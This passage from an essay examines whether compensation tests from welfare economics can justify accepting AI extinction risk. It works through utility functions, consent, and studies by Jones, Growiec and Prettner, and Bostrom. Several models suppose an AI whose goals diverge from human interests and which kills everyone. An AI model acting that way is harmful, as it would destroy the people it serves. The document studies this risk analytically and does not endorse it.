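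Buchanan and Faith's reply to Broome, that what matters is whether everyone affected agrees, is also more convincing in case C than in case B, because nobody in case C is agreeing to a project that is bound to single some people out. But somebody has to obtain the agreement, and Häggström points out that AI companies have asked almost none of the people whose lives they may be risking. He also sees that giving each of eight billion people a veto would stop nearly every large project, so he would settle for a democratic decision by well-informed voters. That is a reasonable standard, but a majority vote falls well short of the unanimity that made the before-the-fact test attractive.

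### Infinity at any odds

Suppose an analyst sides with Broome and wants the after-the-fact cost of case C. There is a 99% chance that nobody needs any compensation and a 1% chance that the cost is infinite. The usual way to deal with an uncertain cost is to multiply each possible amount by its probability and add up the results:

- Case C: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × ∞ = ∞
- Case D: 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × ∞ = ∞

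Subtracting the gains that people enjoy if the disaster doesn't happen makes no difference, because those gains are finite. So the calculation gives the same answer whether the chance of extinction is 20%, 1% or one in a trillion. An AI developer who cut the risk from 20% to 1% would save 1.52 billion lives on average, but the expected cost would not change.

The problem extends to everyday choices, because almost everything people do has some tiny chance of ending in disaster. Häggström guesses that the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street is greater than 1 in 10³⁰. The First World War began after a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo. Staying at home presumably carries some risk of catastrophe too. If every option has an infinite expected cost, the test gives no reason to choose one over another.

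One fix is to replace infinity with a very large price *X* for each life. Case C then costs 80 million times *X* and case D costs 1.6 billion times *X*. Case D costs 20 times as much whatever *X* is, so we can rank the two without choosing a value for *X*.

This works only because it amounts to counting expected deaths. The same method ranks cases B and C as exactly equal. The value of *X* matters a great deal when the analyst asks whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk. The after-the-fact test can't supply that value, because it puts an infinite price on every death.

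### Ranking by the chance of failure

We could try to avoid infinity by asking how likely each change is to fail the test once we know the outcome. Failing by an infinite margin then counts the same as failing by a dollar. On Broome's assumptions, a change fails in any outcome where somebody dies.

| Change | Chance that the test fails | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0% | 0 |
| Case C | 1% | 80 million |
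| Case D | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| One certain death | 100% | 1 |
| Case B | 100% | 80 million |

The rule correctly ranks case C above case D. But it also ranks a 1% chance of killing everyone, or even a 99% chance, above the certain death of one person. It can't rank changes that are certain to kill, so one death and 80 million deaths count as equal. Killing 99% of humanity and killing all of it also count as equal, although the philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between them was enormous.

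The trouble is that the rule depends only on whether anybody dies. If a thousand workers each run an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the chance that at least one dies is 63%. If their employer instead chains them together, so that an accident kills either all of them or none, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the average number of deaths is still one. But the chance that the test fails drops from 63% to 0.1%, so chaining the workers is better under the rule.

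Ordinary policies would do very badly by this standard. In Broome's example, a project exposes each of 50 million people to a 1 in 10 million risk of death. If the risks are independent, the project has a 99.3% chance of killing at least one person. The rule therefore ranks it far below case D, which has an 80% chance of killing nobody and a 20% chance of killing eight billion people.

Someone could reasonably care about failures in this sense because they object to some people benefiting at others' expense. In case B, 7.92 billion people get richer while 80 million die. Case C never has that result, so someone with this objection might prefer it. That could justify ranking C above B, but hardly ranking C above a change that kills one person.

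### Do the losses even out over many projects?

One defence of the compensation test is that nearly everyone comes out ahead over a long run of projects, which means judging the projects together rather than one at a time. DeMartino finds versions of this argument in Hicks's 1941 work and in a 1972 article by the economist Mitchell Polinsky, and he considers it the best defence of the test. Because the argument is that people will actually gain, it doesn't rely on payments that nobody ever makes.

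The mathematics behind it is sound. Suppose each project has an even chance of giving a person $300 or costing them $100. Half of all people lose from the first project. After 20 projects, someone is behind only if they gained from four or fewer, which has about a 0.6% chance of happening. After 100 projects, the chance of being behind is less than one in a million.

Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, tested this in computer simulations. Each simulated government carried out up to 100 projects, paid for them through taxes modelled on American income tax, and gave the benefits to people picked at random. After about 20 projects, roughly 90% of the population had gained overall. The figure stopped there because the richest tenth paid about 70% of the costs. When everybody paid the same tax, most of the simulations left no losers. Even when the government made mistakes and four projects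 in ten turned out to cost more than they were worth, an average of 78% of people still gained overall.

It held up less well when gaining from one project made a person more likely to gain from the next. DeMartino thinks real reforms often follow this pattern. He argues that trade and financial liberalisation in the United States repeatedly benefited investors and high earners, while many displaced workers never found jobs that paid as well.

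For a risk of death, a more basic assumption matters, which is that no early loss stops a person from receiving the later gains that are supposed to make up for it. Zerbe and Scott's simulations measure every cost in money, so nobody in them can die. According to DeMartino, Polinsky addressed the issue explicitly in a footnote, where he assumed that no single loss is large enough to "bankrupt" a person and end their participation in the "game", and that smaller losses never add up to the same effect.

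The assumption already fails in case B for the people who die, and in an extinction it fails for everyone at once. Extinction becomes more likely as the number of projects grows. If each project carries an independent 1% chance of extinction, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 69 of them. If each carries a 20% chance, as in case D, it takes four.

Häggström uses this arithmetic to warn against a fixed limit on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that he would not halt AI development if it had less than a 2% chance of causing extinction. Häggström uses Aaronson's term for this limit, a person's "Faust parameter". Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole. Häggström notes that if companies accepted a 2% risk for each new model, extinction would become more likely than not after a few dozen releases. If the risks were independent, it would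 take 35 releases.

The risks may not be independent. If all AI systems of a certain kind are either safe or deadly for the same reason, the first few releases would largely show which, and each safe release would be evidence that the next will be safe too. The total risk could then stay close to 2%. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the safety of earlier models is weaker evidence than it looks.

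Average gains can hide all this. Suppose every project makes people 50% richer and carries an independent 1% chance of extinction. After 100 projects, average consumption across all possible outcomes is more than 10¹⁷ times its starting level. Yet nobody is alive in 63% of those outcomes, and the average comes entirely from the other 37%. More projects make it less likely that anyone will receive anything, whereas in the earlier example, with gains of $300 and losses of $100, they brought each person closer to the average.

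The possibility of extinction also makes promised later gains worth less from the start. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people who accept that extinction is possible put less weight on the future. If each project has a 2% chance of ending the series, someone who loses today should value a gain from the fiftieth project after this one at about 36% of its face value. A loser who would otherwise have been content to wait might reasonably ask for compensation now.

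Defenders of the test could reply that people have already benefited a great deal from earlier innovations in the series. DeMartino quotes the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who contrasts life on $3 a day before two centuries of innovation with life on $137 a day afterward. Someone who dies at 60 in an AI catastrophe may still have had a longer and much better life than they would have had without any of that innovation, though the same is probably not true of small children who die in it.

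But a government considering case C can decline this one project, or wait until the risk is lower, without giving up the gains from two centuries of innovation. It has those gains whether or not it approves the project, so they can't compensate for the project's risk. Later projects can't compensate for it either if the disaster happens, because there won't be any.

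## Could people be compensated in advance for a risk of extinction?

The before-the-fact test can use how much money people would accept to bear a risk of extinction, because everyone is still alive when the risk is proposed. A modest sum is enough for a very small risk. The required sum rises steeply as the risk grows, and on one standard set of assumptions, no sum is enough once the risk reaches about 14%.

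### The price of a risk

Let u(c) stand for the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year in which they consume c, and let the utility of being dead be zero. Suppose the person can raise their consumption permanently to a higher level, c′, by accepting a one-time risk of death, p. They survive to enjoy the higher level with probability 1 − p, so they should accept if

(1 − p) × u(c′) ≥ u(c)

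The price of the risk is the smallest increase in consumption that meets this condition.

To put numbers on it, we need to know how good it is to be alive compared with having more money. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for an American aged 40 with 40 years left. That is $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times the $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year. He sets average consumption at 1 and picks utility functions that fit this ratio, including u(c) = 7 − 1/c and u(c) = 6 + log c, which both give a utility of 6 at average consumption.

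Jones uses these functions to study how much risk a society should take for faster growth. He doesn't calculate how much people would need to be paid, but the amounts follow from his numbers with a little algebra. With the first function, an average person's consumption would need to rise to (1 − p)/(1 − 7p) times its present level. With the second, it would need to rise to e^(6p/(1 − p)) times that level.

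| Risk of death | Consumption needed if u = 7 − 1/c | Consumption needed if u = 6 + log c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 1.95 |
| 14% | 43 | 2.66 |
| 20% | No sum is enough | 4.48 |
| 50% | No sum is enough | 403 |

At a 1% risk the functions agree, and someone on $40,000 would ask for about $2,600 more a year. Under the first function, their consumption would have to triple to compensate for a 10% risk, and no amount of money would be enough at one in seven, or 14.3%.

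This happens because utility can't exceed 7 under the first function, however much a person consumes, and the average American already has 6. Since money can add at most 1 and death takes away 6, the risk is worth taking only if the odds of surviving are better than six to one. Linnerooth suggests why money might be unable to provide so much of the value of a life. In her model, people get some of their wellbeing from consumption and some from a joy of living, such as the pleasure of watching a sunset, that doesn't depend on consumption.

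### Is there really a limit?

Under the log function, a large enough rise in consumption could compensate people for any risk of death short of certainty. For a 99% risk, consumption would have to rise to about 10²⁵⁸ times its present level, which no economy could provide.

Both answers are hard to accept. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* sets out an argument by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. They imagine someone with one year left to live, who can swap that year for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years and otherwise kills them at once. A second ticket raises the prize to 100 years and a third raises it to 1,000, each for another 0.1% risk. Each ticket seems worth taking, but someone who takes 5,000 of them has less than a 1% chance of surviving. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it implies that a big enough prize justifies almost certain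 disaster, and "timid" if it implies that sometimes no prize justifies a small risk. They argue that every theory is one or the other. When the prize is consumption, the log function is reckless and 7 − 1/c is timid.

Evidence about people's behaviour doesn't settle which function is closer to the truth. The two functions differ in how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer, which economists measure as relative risk aversion. It is 1 for the log function and 2 for 7 − 1/c. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, report that research in finance and macroeconomics puts relative risk aversion between 2 and 5. If we keep Jones's ratio of six, the largest risk that money can compensate for is 14.3% when relative risk aversion is 2, 7.7% when it is 3 and 4% when it is 5.

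But Martin and Pindyck also cite conflicting evidence. The value of a statistical life seems to rise by only 0.5% to 0.6% when income rises by 1%, and the economist Louis Kaplow showed that this is too slow to be consistent with any relative risk aversion above 1. Under 7 − 1/c, the value would rise by more than 2% around average consumption, and even under the log function it would rise by more than 1%.

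The 14.3% limit follows from one reasonable choice of function and hasn't been measured in people. Wage data can't show whether a limit exists, because nobody has ever offered a worker 403 times their consumption to accept a 50% chance of death. The prices for a 1% risk are much more reliable, since the two functions barely differ at that level of risk.

### The people who can't be paid

The limit also depends on how much a person already consumes, because people who consume more have less left to gain from money. No sum can compensate someone who consumes c times the average once the risk reaches 1/(7c). This limit is about 7% at twice the average consumption and 1.4% at ten times.

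| Present consumption | Increase needed for a 1% risk if u = 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.6% |
| $40,000 | 6.5% |
| $80,000 | 15% |
| $200,000 | 52% |
| $400,000 | 230% |
| $571,000 or more | No sum is enough |

Jones notes that people on low incomes should be more willing to gamble with their lives for a much higher standard of living, and rich people much less willing. This difference is a serious problem for the compensation test, because the test adds up the compensation each person would require. If even one person consumes more than about 14 times the American average, the total for a 1% risk is infinite.

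This changes the result for case C. If everyone consumes $40,000, it passes, because people need a 6.5% increase and get 50%. A 50% increase would cover a risk of up to 5.3%. If consumption varies, people who consume more than about $194,000 need an increase of more than 50%, but others could give them part of their gains. If anyone consumes $800,000, case C fails, because no amount of money would compensate that person for the 1% risk. Case B fails for the same reason if that person faces the same 1% risk of dying and cares about nobody else. The before-the-fact test was supposed to avoid infinite prices, but it doesn't in these cases.

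Case D fails the test even for the average consumer. Under the first function, no increase in consumption would compensate that person for the 20% risk. Under the second, consumption would have to rise to 4.48 times its present level, but AI raises it to only 1.5 times.

We shouldn't take the $571,000 threshold too literally. The function that produces it also implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is plainly false of the many people who live on less, so it may be wrong about rich people too. But any function with a ceiling produces such a threshold, and wherever it lies, one person above it can make the whole project fail.

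The limit applies to money, but other goods, such as extra years of life, might avoid it. Someone with 40 years left who faces a 20% risk would break even if surviving gave them 50 years at the same consumption, since 80% of 50 is 40. This holds for rich and poor alike. Jones finds that longer lives greatly increase the risk that is worth taking. But the gainers can't transfer years of their own lives, so the extra years would have to come from AI itself.

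### Paying to be rid of the risk

The prices so far measure willingness to accept. If people already face the risk, we can instead ask what fraction of their consumption they would permanently give up to remove it. With u = 7 − 1/c, an average person would give up 6p/(1 + 6p).

| Risk | Least they would accept to run it | Most they would pay to remove it | Small-risk price scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
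| 1% | 6.5% | 5.7% | 6% |
| 5% | 46% | 23% | 30% |
| 10% | 200% | 37.5% | 60% |
| 20% | No sum is enough | 55% | 120% |
| 100% | No sum is enough | 86% | 600% |

All figures are shares of present consumption. Willingness to pay stays finite, like the ransom in Cook and Graham, and rises with every increase in the risk, so it can rank any two risks of extinction. An average person would give up six sevenths of their consumption to avoid certain death, because this function makes life on the remaining seventh no better than death. Martin and Pindyck get nearly the same number with a similar method. They value a life at seven times lifetime consumption instead of six, and treat a death as equivalent to an 88% drop in consumption.

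The last column shows the result of multiplying the usual price of a small risk by the size of a large one. People would supposedly pay 120% of everything they consume to avoid a 20% risk. Martin and Pindyck warn that a value of a statistical life, applied to a whole country, can easily exceed the country's entire output over the next 40 years. They also cite an estimate by Julien Hugonnier and colleagues that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death, although the same data give a value of a statistical life of $8.4 million. The estimate is low because it is limited by what people can afford. They would give up nearly everything, which comes to roughly $447,000.

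Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, describe a second reason why prices for small risks can't simply be scaled up to large ones. Someone who will probably die anyway has little reason to save money, so they will pay more for the same reduction in risk. In Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, a rational player should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one. With Jones's function, an average player would give up 75% of their consumption in the first situation and 55% in the second. The same effect appears in case D, where cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 6.9% of consumption, compared with 5.7% for removing the 1% risk in case C.

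For an ordinary death, this "dead-anyway" effect exaggerates the value of safety to society, because money the victim doesn't spend goes to somebody else. After an extinction, nobody is left to use the money saved by spending less on prevention, so the higher value is correct.

We can also use such payments to judge a whole change, including its benefits. Measured by the equivalent variation, case C is as good for an average person as a 37% rise in consumption with no added risk, and case D is as bad as a 48% fall. Both figures are finite and rank the cases sensibly.

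This isn't the standard compensation test, and it gives rich people a lot of influence. To remove a 1% risk of extinction, someone on $40,000 would pay about $2,300 a year and someone on $800,000 would pay about $465,000. The richer person's life then counts as much as the lives of about 200 people on $40,000, which repeats the problem of Dives and Lazarus. The survey evidence behind such figures is also poor. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues cite a review of 405 studies of the value of a statistical life. Fewer than a fifth of the studies showed that people's answers depended on the size of the risk reduction. People who struggle to price a 1 in 100,000 risk to themselves may not do better with a risk of extinction.

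### When the status quo decides

People may demand far more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it, so a change can fail the compensation test and undoing it can fail too. This is the opposite of Scitovsky's reversal, in which both the change and undoing it pass.

Suppose 99 people each consume $40,000 a year and one person consumes $800,000. An AI project would raise the consumption of the 99 by half, to $60,000 each, and do nothing for the rich person. It would also create a 1% chance that all 100 die.

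Suppose the project hasn't started. The 99 would gain a lot, but no sum would compensate the rich person for the risk, so the project fails the test.

Now suppose the project is already running and somebody proposes to shut it down for good before the danger has passed. The rich person would pay up to $465,000 a year for the shutdown. Each of the other 99 people would lose $20,000 a year but escape the risk, so each would ask for about $14,800 a year in compensation. Together they would ask for $1.46 million a year, which is more than the rich person would pay, so shutting the project down also fails the test.

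So a government that follows the test should block the project if it hasn't begun and protect it if it has, even though the people, the money and the danger are the same in both cases. If failing the test were a reason to reject a change, a developer would have a strong incentive to start before anyone applied the test. Broome's more modest view, that failing proves nothing, avoids this conclusion but leaves the government without advice.

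The choice between the two results depends on what people are entitled to, which can't be worked out from the arithmetic. If everyone has a right not to be exposed to extinction, the developers need to buy permission, and willingness to accept is the correct measure. If the developers have a right to proceed, everyone else has to pay them to stop. Most people would probably find the first view more natural for a risk of death.

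### Where would the money come from?

In the condition at the start of this section, people enjoy the higher consumption only if they survive. The name "before-the-fact" can therefore mislead, because people agree to the price in advance but receive most of the money later, and only if the disaster doesn't happen.

Compensating everyone today would require goods that don't exist yet. If everyone faces a 1% risk and consumes the average amount, each person needs 6.5% more consumption as compensation. Moving money from one person to another doesn't help, because the person who gives it up then needs even more. Borrowing against the future wealth from AI has the same problem, since somebody must consume less now to make the loan, and the lender faces the risk too.

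Insurance companies normally solve a version of this problem by moving money from people who are lucky to people who aren't. Cook and Graham point out in a footnote that fair insurance needs a large group of insurers whose total wealth is the same whatever happens. Independent deaths in a large population nearly meet this condition, but extinction doesn't come close because it would leave no insurers.

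Even a bet on one's own survival works better when people die separately. Cook and Graham note that some people will sensibly buy an annuity, which pays only while they live, instead of life insurance. In case B, 100 people could agree that whoever dies leaves their share to the other 99. Each survivor would get about 1% more, towards the 6.5% they need. In case C the same agreement would raise nothing, because if anyone dies, there are no survivors to receive a share.

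Early benefits could help a little. Suppose AI raises consumption for ten years before anyone has to run the risk, and a person has 40 years left. Only three quarters of their remaining life is then at stake, so the largest risk that money could compensate for, ignoring discounting, rises from 14.3% to 19%. That is still just short of case D. Commitment is also a problem, because after ten good years people would have good reason to refuse the risk if they could still keep the gains.

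### Does accepting the money count as consent?

Suppose the developers do find the money and everyone takes it. This might seem to settle the matter, because people have agreed to the risk. The legal scholar Posner (1980) defended a similar idea for ordinary economic losses in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law*. He argued that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided that nobody defrauded or coerced them. A business owner who loses customers to a competitor is in much the same position, because the chance of high profits compensated them for the risk in advance.

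The philosopher Jules Coleman replied that compensation is different from consent. If someone takes your car and leaves its full value in cash, you have been compensated, but you never agreed to sell. A person can also agree to run a risk without agreeing to the loss. If the lottery player has no right to complain about losing, that could be because the lottery was fair, rather than because the player consented to the loss.

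Coleman's objection is stronger for extinction than for lotteries, because people can decline to buy a ticket but can't opt out of a risk that could kill everyone. A person who knows that the project will go ahead anyway should take any payment offered, even if no sum would have made them agree to the project. In case D, someone who would refuse every price in a free choice would still be better off with an extra dollar, so accepting it shows only that they prefer the risk with a dollar to the risk without one.

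Real consent would require the power to stop the project, which is the veto that Häggström thought would block nearly everything. One person's agreement also can't cover anyone else. A climber who accepts a 1% risk of death mostly risks their own life, while a person who agrees to case C is agreeing to a risk that everyone else must face too, including about two billion children. Parents often accept risks for their children, usually for the child's benefit, so a parent might reasonably accept case C. Another parent might just as reasonably refuse, but both children would face the same risk.

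Posner knew that nobody can ask everyone about everything, so he allowed for implied consent. He thought drivers would agree in advance to a cheaper system of accident law even though some of them would later lose by it. We could likewise ask whether people would accept case C if offered it. On Jones's numbers, the average American would, and a sufficiently rich one would not. But the before-the-fact test already consists of answering this question. If consent means only the result of that test, it can't be a further reason to trust the test.

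## What do cost-benefit studies of AI's extinction risk find?

A few economists and one philosopher have calculated how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI, or how much to spend on reducing it. Their estimates of the highest acceptable risk range from below 0.3% to 97%. Most of the gap comes from what they assume about how quickly extra money stops making people better off and whether AI would lengthen people's lives as well as make them richer.

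Most of these studies model one representative person, or a planner acting for a population of identical people, and calculate which choice gives that person the highest expected utility. None of them calculates what each person would need to be paid. If people were identical, this method would be close to the before-the-fact test, because anything that improved the representative person's prospects would improve everybody's and so pass without any payments. But the two methods can still give different answers about how far to go.

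### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's 2023 paper, running a powerful AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it. If they survive, their consumption stays permanently at the level it has reached. Jones tries yearly risks of 1% and 2% and says that both numbers are made up.

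A year of life is worth about six years' consumption to the average American. If running the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the first year therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and gains 10%, so the AI is worth running. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the cost of another year then equals the gain.

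| Utility function | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 7 − 1/c (relative risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| Relative risk aversion of 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a 2% yearly risk, the first year brings an expected loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%, so nobody should run the AI at all, whichever utility function they have. Running it is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below a sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7%. With log utility, a small change in the guessed risk can therefore move the best choice from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all.

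The compensation test gives a different answer because it compares a proposal only with the status quo, not with better alternatives. For the person with utility 7 − 1/c and a 1% yearly risk, any run of up to ten years is better than no AI, even though a ten-year run carries a total risk of 9.6% and stopping after four and a half years would be better. With log utility, runs of up to 95 years pass, and a 95-year run has a 61% chance of causing extinction. A developer who proposed the whole run as one project could therefore get approval for many years that make everyone worse off. Applying the test again each year would avoid this.

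### Longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or, in an extreme version, becomes infinite at once. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
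|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When relative risk aversion is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%. This is half the 14.3% limit that the same function gave for a person whose consumption would otherwise stay the same. The limit is lower here because consumption would grow even without AI, and on Jones's discounting, that growth would deliver half of the possible gain.

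Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk far more than greater wealth does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years.

Jones also tries putting much more weight on the future. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk then falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives and rises to 91% if it does. The 91% figure partly reflects population growth, because the model keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. It therefore no longer measures only what people alive today would accept.

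Jones ends by warning that the model cannot distinguish case B from case C, and adds that many people feel the two are different, which could justify lower limits.

### How much to spend on safety

Suppose that people are going to build AI anyway. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, asks how much of their income they should spend on making it safer. If *s* is the share of income they spend, the best choice satisfies

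s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01. A cautious figure for the risk is 1%. The value of a life is $10 million, or about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumed in 2023. Multiplying the effectiveness (0.01) by the risk (0.01) and by 180 gives 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income to reduce the risk.

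A fuller version of the model assumes that spending becomes less effective as it grows. In the baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, but it was zero in a third of them.

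These figures come from a January 2025 draft, and the larger ones are hard to reconcile with the value of life they assume. Jones calculates that eliminating the half of the risk that can be removed would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and only cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. The draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

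Counting all ten years on both sides changes the results a lot. People should spend nothing until the risk reaches about 2.4%, then 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. The simple formula has the same problem. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's income, which would be 0.18% a year if spread over a decade.

In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones makes a weaker claim, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered. He also keeps a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. The comparison shows what people will do when frightened, but Jones concedes in the draft that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

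Jones asks how much people are willing to pay for their own safety, which assumes that they must pay for it and leaves aside what the developers might owe them.

Martin and Pindyck also use willingness to pay, but they cover catastrophes that destroy wealth, kill people or do both. To put these on one scale, they convert deaths into the fall in consumption that would be equally bad. If a death is as bad as an 88% fall, as in the earlier figures, a disaster that kills a random 1% of people is about as bad as a permanent 6.5% fall in everyone's consumption. Killing everyone is as bad as leaving everyone alive on an eighth of what they have now. That may be right for one selfish person, but extinction, unlike poverty, would leave humanity no chance of becoming rich again.

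### Is AI worth building at all?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI takes over economic decisions and consumption grows by 30% a year. In their model, everyone dies at once if the AI's goals don't match human interests. A planner with relative risk aversion of 1.5, who discounts the future at 3% a year, should build the AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. With log utility, the limit is 45%.

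They also consider an AI that works well for a time and then is certain to kill everyone. The planner with log utility should still build it if extinction is at least 42 years away. If the planner's risk aversion is 1.5, extinction would have to be at least 196 years away.

The 0.28% limit is much stricter than anything in Jones because Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. With risk aversion of 1.5, people are then already at 99.5% of the highest utility they could ever have, so AI can raise their utility only slightly. This way of measuring consumption also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones's figure, based on what Americans accept for taking small risks, is six. Putting Jones's figure into the same model raises the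 limit to about 16%.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make a risky AI safe. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Because consumption is growing by 30% a year, people who gave up that much would be back at today's level in about seven years. The result is less sensitive to the value of life. With Jones's figure, the planner would still give up 80%.

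They calculate this payment as an equivalent variation, but their model has only one planner, so nobody gains at anyone else's expense or needs compensation. Their case for not building AI at all depends mostly on the 0.28%, but their case for spending far more on safety doesn't depend on it.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of money. He argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. His conclusion surprised many readers because his earlier work in philosophy did much to draw attention to extinction risk.

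His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

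(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI gave people only 20 more years, they would have 60 instead of 40, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom considers a 3% yearly discount when he studies timing. Applied to the simple choice, the same discount reduces the value of 1,400 years and lowers the limit to 44%.

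Waiting could make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's first timing model, safety research cuts the chance of disaster by a fixed percentage each year. From his formula, the best moment to launch is when that chance has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after it (0.07%) and r is the speed of safety progress. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to get there.

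| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If research is very slow, waiting achieves little and leads to more deaths, while if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense only when the speed of research is between these extremes, or when the starting risk is extremely high. If the risk starts at 1%, as in case C, people should launch immediately unless research can remove more than 90% of that risk in a year.

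Bostrom's later models assume that safety research will go fastest just after developers build a superintelligent system and before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing, usually for some months or a few years.

If people cared only about their own expected years and everyone received the treatment, a launch below the limit would improve each person's prospects, so it would pass the before-the-fact test without any payments. Bostrom doesn't need to assume that everyone receives the treatment, because he works with the average. He notes in a footnote that the chance of disaster could also represent the expected share of people killed. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years would then count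 as an improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. That launch would also pass the before-the-fact test if nobody knew in advance who would die.

### What the patient wants

Häggström, who also argues for informed consent, replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*, objecting that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Many people want their grandchildren to grow up and humanity to continue, and a count of their own remaining years leaves out these wishes.

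Bostrom does discuss people who care about others. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of the young, but the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. This argument covers only concern for people who are already alive. Even a mild wish for humanity to continue changes his timing a lot. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make extinction less likely should wait about 11 years, when the risk would be about 6%, instead of 8 months.

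Other critics point out that superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. He models a sharp fall in the death rate but doesn't estimate how likely it is. If medicine alone doubled the 40 years to 80, the best wait in the same example would grow from 8 months to 6.6 years.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before a launch. The surgery comparison is weakest on this point, because a patient with heart disease decides about their own operation, whereas a launch would affect eight billion people, including healthy children who might prefer to wait for a safer one.

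Bostrom replies to critics that he is working out what follows from one moral view, which considers only existing people, and doesn't claim this view is the whole truth. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström calls this a deniability clause and worries that AI companies will use the conclusion without the qualifications. It is fair to study one view at a time, but 97% is then the answer to a narrow question, not a level of risk that anyone should accept.

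### How large do people think the risk is?

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord put AI's share at about 10 percentage points in 2020.

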